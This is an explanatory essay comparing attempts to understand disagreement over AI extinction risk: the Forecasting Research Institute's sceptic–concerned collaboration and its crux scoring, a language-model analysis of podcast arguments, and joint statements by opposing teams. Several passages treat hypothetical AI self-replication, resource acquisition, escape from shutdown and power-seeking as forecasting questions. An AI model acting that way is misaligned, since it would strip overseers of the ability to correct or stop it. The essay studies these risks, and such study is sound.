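The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had a reputation for careful reasoning and being easy to work with. The institute also wanted 11 "concerned" participants who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded a lot of work on AI safety and also paid for this project. The institute then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

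Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where the moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

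| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussion itself reduced the disagreement very little. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the other three cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the only reason given that sounds like the result of an argument. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected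 a typo.

### How well each group stated the other's case

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings and compared what each group said for itself with what the other group said for it:

| Argument a group gave for its own view | Did the other group's summary include it? |
|---|---|
| **Sceptics:** many things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
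| Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples | Yes |
| There isn't enough evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | No |
| People can probably solve alignment and keep control | Partly (people have controlled other dangerous technologies) |
| 2100 is too soon | No |
| **Concerned:** many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
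| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Yes |
| AIs with very different goals will probably seek power and self-preservation | Yes |
| Alignment is hard | Yes |
| Short-term incentives make developers careless | Yes |

Both summaries are very good by the standards of the public quarrel. Neither caricatures pessimists as fearing robots that come alive, or optimists as thinking nothing can go wrong. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, even seems to have written the pessimists' case in a pessimist's voice, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

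A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' answers left out the argument about survival. The full report confirms this. The omission is awkward because that argument is the pessimists' reply to the first item on the sceptics' list. Someone who doesn't know the argument could easily suppose that pessimists have forgotten to multiply their probabilities.

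But the omission doesn't show that the sceptics had never understood the argument. The survey asked for the best arguments, so a sceptic who understood this one but thought it weak had no reason to list it. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant, Yael, as giving it in that part of the survey, and Yael's entire remark was "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". At least one sceptic, Blake, had certainly heard the argument, on a call where a concerned participant called Wesley said that the future could go many ways and "very few of them leave humans alive". Teshi, another concerned participant, gave a description on the forum that both sides could probably have accepted: sceptics assume success unless several things go wrong, while the concerned assume failure unless several things go right.

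The concerned group's summary had gaps too. It had no heading for the sceptics' doubt that AIs would want to harm people, or for their view that 2100 is too soon. Some individual answers came close, such as Yael's remark that there might be "no point" in killing everybody. Leaving out timing matters more, because it was one of the groups' main disagreements.

The institute's method of judging understanding was fairly weak. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the answers themselves, knowing who had written them. They asked participants what they thought of the other group in general, but not whether it had understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. In their comments, some people on both sides said the other group still misunderstood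 them. The institute could have run a small ideological Turing test with almost no extra work by mixing up the answers and asking each group to identify those written by the other side.

By the end of the eight weeks, the participants misrepresented each other very little. Rosenberg and colleagues report no similar survey from the start of the project, so nobody can say how much the participants had improved. They probably had improved, given how much time they spent restating each other's views, but some may have understood the other side from the beginning.

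### How the institute scored a crux

The researchers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts that took ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each. Nearly all the questions concerned events before the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

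A useful crux has to be uncertain, and the answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these requirements by calculating how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she'll put the risk at 28%, and if it doesn't, at 15.7%. Their figures match the usual measure of uncertainty from information theory, which for a probability p is:

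H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is now 0.217. The answer will change it to 0.258 or 0.189, for an average of 0.35 × 0.258 + 0.65 × 0.189, or about 0.213. The answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which is about as much as the highest-ranked questions offered the concerned group. For each person's own best question, the median reduction was about 5% among the concerned participants and 10% among the sceptics.

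The institute also calculated how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people, for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question involved METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and escape being switched off. Versions of this question came top for 49 pairs. Blake and Yael were the pair in the middle of the ranking:

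| | Risk now | If METR finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding these abilities, and Yael gave it 31.5%. The institute combined these into about 22%. The average gap once the answer is known would therefore be 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure of disagreement and calculated a reduction of 5.35%. On either measure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

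Blake and Yael wouldn't reach a middle position, either. If METR found the abilities, both would become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise so much more than Blake's that the gap between them would widen. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing and Yael became a little less worried.

### Why no question did better

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

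The institute also suggests, too pessimistically, that people who disagree this much are unlikely to have a very good crux, because they would already disagree less if one existed. Its own report describes two hypothetical people who put the risk at 1% and 40% but agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would settle almost all of their disagreement. The real participants were harder to reconcile because they also disagreed about what each event would mean for the risk.

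If most careful thinkers accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics cared more about whether people were developing technologies that could kill everyone, and whether AIs had shown harmful power-seeking in practice.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the typical superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was mere conformity, because if someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that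 would convince you too. But the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all in response to the alignment researchers, so on average that question would increase the disagreement between the two groups by about 10%.

Several topics that come up constantly in public hardly mattered. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write hit apps and journal articles, and whether the government would require testing. Another was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this was more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), and their median estimate of the risk if it happened was 0.12%. So if AI does succeed at mathematics and the sceptics barely change their minds, they will be acting consistently with their own forecasts rather than being stubborn.

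The exact scores aren't very reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the METR question twice with only slightly different wording, and the concerned group's median answer was 40% after ten minutes on the question and 25% after an hour. Wesley called another forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who would judge the result. On LessWrong, a reader of the institute's summary complained that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

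### Where they agreed over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

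| Median chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians needn't add up, which is why the sceptics' first three figures come to about 40% instead of 30%.)

The groups therefore largely agreed on how likely AI is to eventually do something terrible, but disagreed on when. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. In follow-up calls and written comments, sceptics said that some important tasks might need people for a long time, as happened with driving. They also thought robots would improve more slowly than software, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop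 powerful AI but not deploy it widely.

The agreement looks greater than it is because it covers such a wide range of outcomes. On whether AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, the two sides' medians were 12% and 0.02%, a factor of 600 apart. Nobody will check a forecast for the year 3023, so it is easy to agree on one. If the main danger is centuries away, people also have much more time to prepare for it.

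Still, the survey is good evidence against the idea that people with a low P(doom) are complacent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Blake put the name "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because Blake was concerned about the risk too.

The concerned participants gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But the concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what such growth would mean for risk. Six of the 11 thought it would make a catastrophe less likely, because it would suggest that people could control powerful AI, and the other five thought it would make one more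 likely.

### A small sample and an interested funder

Each group had only 11 people, so its median is one person's answer. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly but were pleasant to work with, which excluded the undecided and the people who make the public dispute bitter. Nobody's final estimate was above 55%, so the concerned group had no one as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters, while the concerned participants were all described as experts, so some of the differences between the groups could come from their professions. People who build AI for a living or invest in it might have behaved differently.

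Open Philanthropy's role also deserves some suspicion. Its staff recommended concerned participants and suggested reading for the sceptics, including a series of essays by its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. They also supplied one of the experts who answered the sceptics' questions. Rosenberg and colleagues don't mention comparable sceptical reading for the concerned group.

If the funder hoped to convert the sceptics, it failed. The unequal preparation matters more for the results on mutual understanding, because the sceptics had more help learning the other side's case. The funder also influenced who spoke for the pessimists, but asking people who know a field to recommend its best advocates is a sensible way to avoid judging a side by its weakest ones.

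The institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails well, and wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The institute offers both ideas only as topics for further research. Most of the sceptics had already distinguished themselves as forecasters, which presumably takes some conscientiousness, so their punctuality is weak evidence about optimists in general.

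### How readers explained the result

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and doubted that such arguments could predict the future.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments about other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they might be engaging in special pleading for an idea they're attached to. The objection is fair, and the institute lists it among the questions it would like to study.

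Another commenter attributed the difference to the burden of proof. A sceptic can just point to history, while a pessimist needs a longer argument for why the future will be different, whether or not they especially like theory.

A third person accepted this but didn't think it helped the pessimists, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. They saw an "extremely strong signal" in the argument's failure to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. They also thought pessimists had more reason to be biased, since pessimists would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

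The result is some evidence against high estimates of the risk, but it doesn't show which group was reasoning badly. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two, and in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was only weakly related to people's views of long-term risk. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade 11 well-informed people.

### Reconstructing the argument from a podcast

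Few people who argue about AI will spend 31 hours on a project with their opponents. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to map the disagreement without involving the participants. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's two- to three-hour podcast conversations with researchers, executives and writers, recorded from 2018 to March 2026.

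The models summarised what each guest had said about AI, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including some that the guest had left unstated. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Koçak and colleagues then paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same person, and had the models look for premises that conflicted. They called a conflict a "root" if it didn't depend on another one:

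| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests therefore disagreed mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and less often about what would be good or bad. This counts against the suspicion that optimists typically don't mind if machines replace us. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average, against 5.47), which fits the commenter's idea that pessimists have to explain more.

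The project also counted how many guests relied on each line of reasoning, which could help people avoid weak men. Twelve pessimists relied on the idea of a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, and ten optimists relied on the idea that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence. A critic who answers either argument is at least answering something several people have said, though guests on one podcast aren't a random sample.

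The comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy shows that the method can usefully clarify real disagreements, but also that it has limits. The models found seven conflicts and traced them to three underlying questions. One is whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones in time. Another is whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

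The third root is more doubtful because its two premises could easily both be true. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. They probably disagree about whether gradual progress gives people enough time to make the systems safe, but that disagreement isn't in the quoted premises. The models derived all four remaining conflicts from this root.

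LeCun assumes that "doomers" expect a single machine to take over suddenly, and the models labelled this portrayal of his opponents a factual premise. Yampolskiy's argument, as the models extracted it, doesn't require such a takeover. Koçak and colleagues say they don't judge whether premises are accurate, so their method can repeat a caricature. A careful reader who sees the two arguments side by side can still notice the mismatch.

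Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' summaries rather than the recordings, and they didn't check the conflicts between arguments. Koçak and colleagues don't report asking any of the guests whether they accepted the account of their views.

Koçak and colleagues think their method gives bystanders "much of the same map" as the adversarial collaboration. That's partly right, since neither project found that values were the main problem. But the collaboration found a deep disagreement about which kinds of argument to trust, and the podcast study has no separate category for that. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that in unclear cases they counted disputes about what makes good evidence as disputes about values. The study could reduce misrepresentation among people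 who read it, though nobody has tested this. It wasn't meant to reduce disagreement between the guests.

### Conversations and a joint statement

In 2021, Yudkowsky held a series of long text conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, about how hard alignment would be. Ngo was less pessimistic, but he was not an optimist like Marc Andreessen. MIRI published the conversations at length, along with summaries and Yudkowsky's comments on them. The two men still disagreed at the end, but the published record showed patient readers in detail what Yudkowsky would and wouldn't accept as his view, which probably reduced misrepresentation a little.

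A more recent attempt involved the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025. At first the teams seemed unlikely to agree on much. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The *AI 2027* team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make the other team's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor devoted a section to why a middle ground was hard to find. But members of the two teams had also debated one another individually.

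In November 2025, five people from the two sides jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The article opens by describing both positions. Three of the five expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and swarms of machines that collect a star's energy. The other two expect gradual improvements like those that followed earlier inventions. All five put their names to both descriptions, which is close to Anatol Rapoport's advice to state an opponent's position in terms the opponent would accept.

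Kapoor and the other four agree that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and they support transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can keep track of the technology. They also oppose letting AI improve itself unmonitored, and favour spreading its benefits through the economy.

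Of all these efforts, the joint statement most clearly reduced misrepresentation, at least between the two teams. It did little to bring their forecasts closer, but it showed that they disagreed less about policy than one would expect from those forecasts. The teams also wrote the compromise themselves, so nobody had to guess whether they would accept it.

The agreement is still limited. Neither Yudkowsky nor Andreessen signed it, and a list of shared views leaves out whatever the two teams disagreed about. The teams may also support the same measures for different reasons. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could want audits to catch a dangerous system before it escapes, while someone who doesn't could want them for the same reasons they want banks audited. A government can require the audits without deciding which of them is right.
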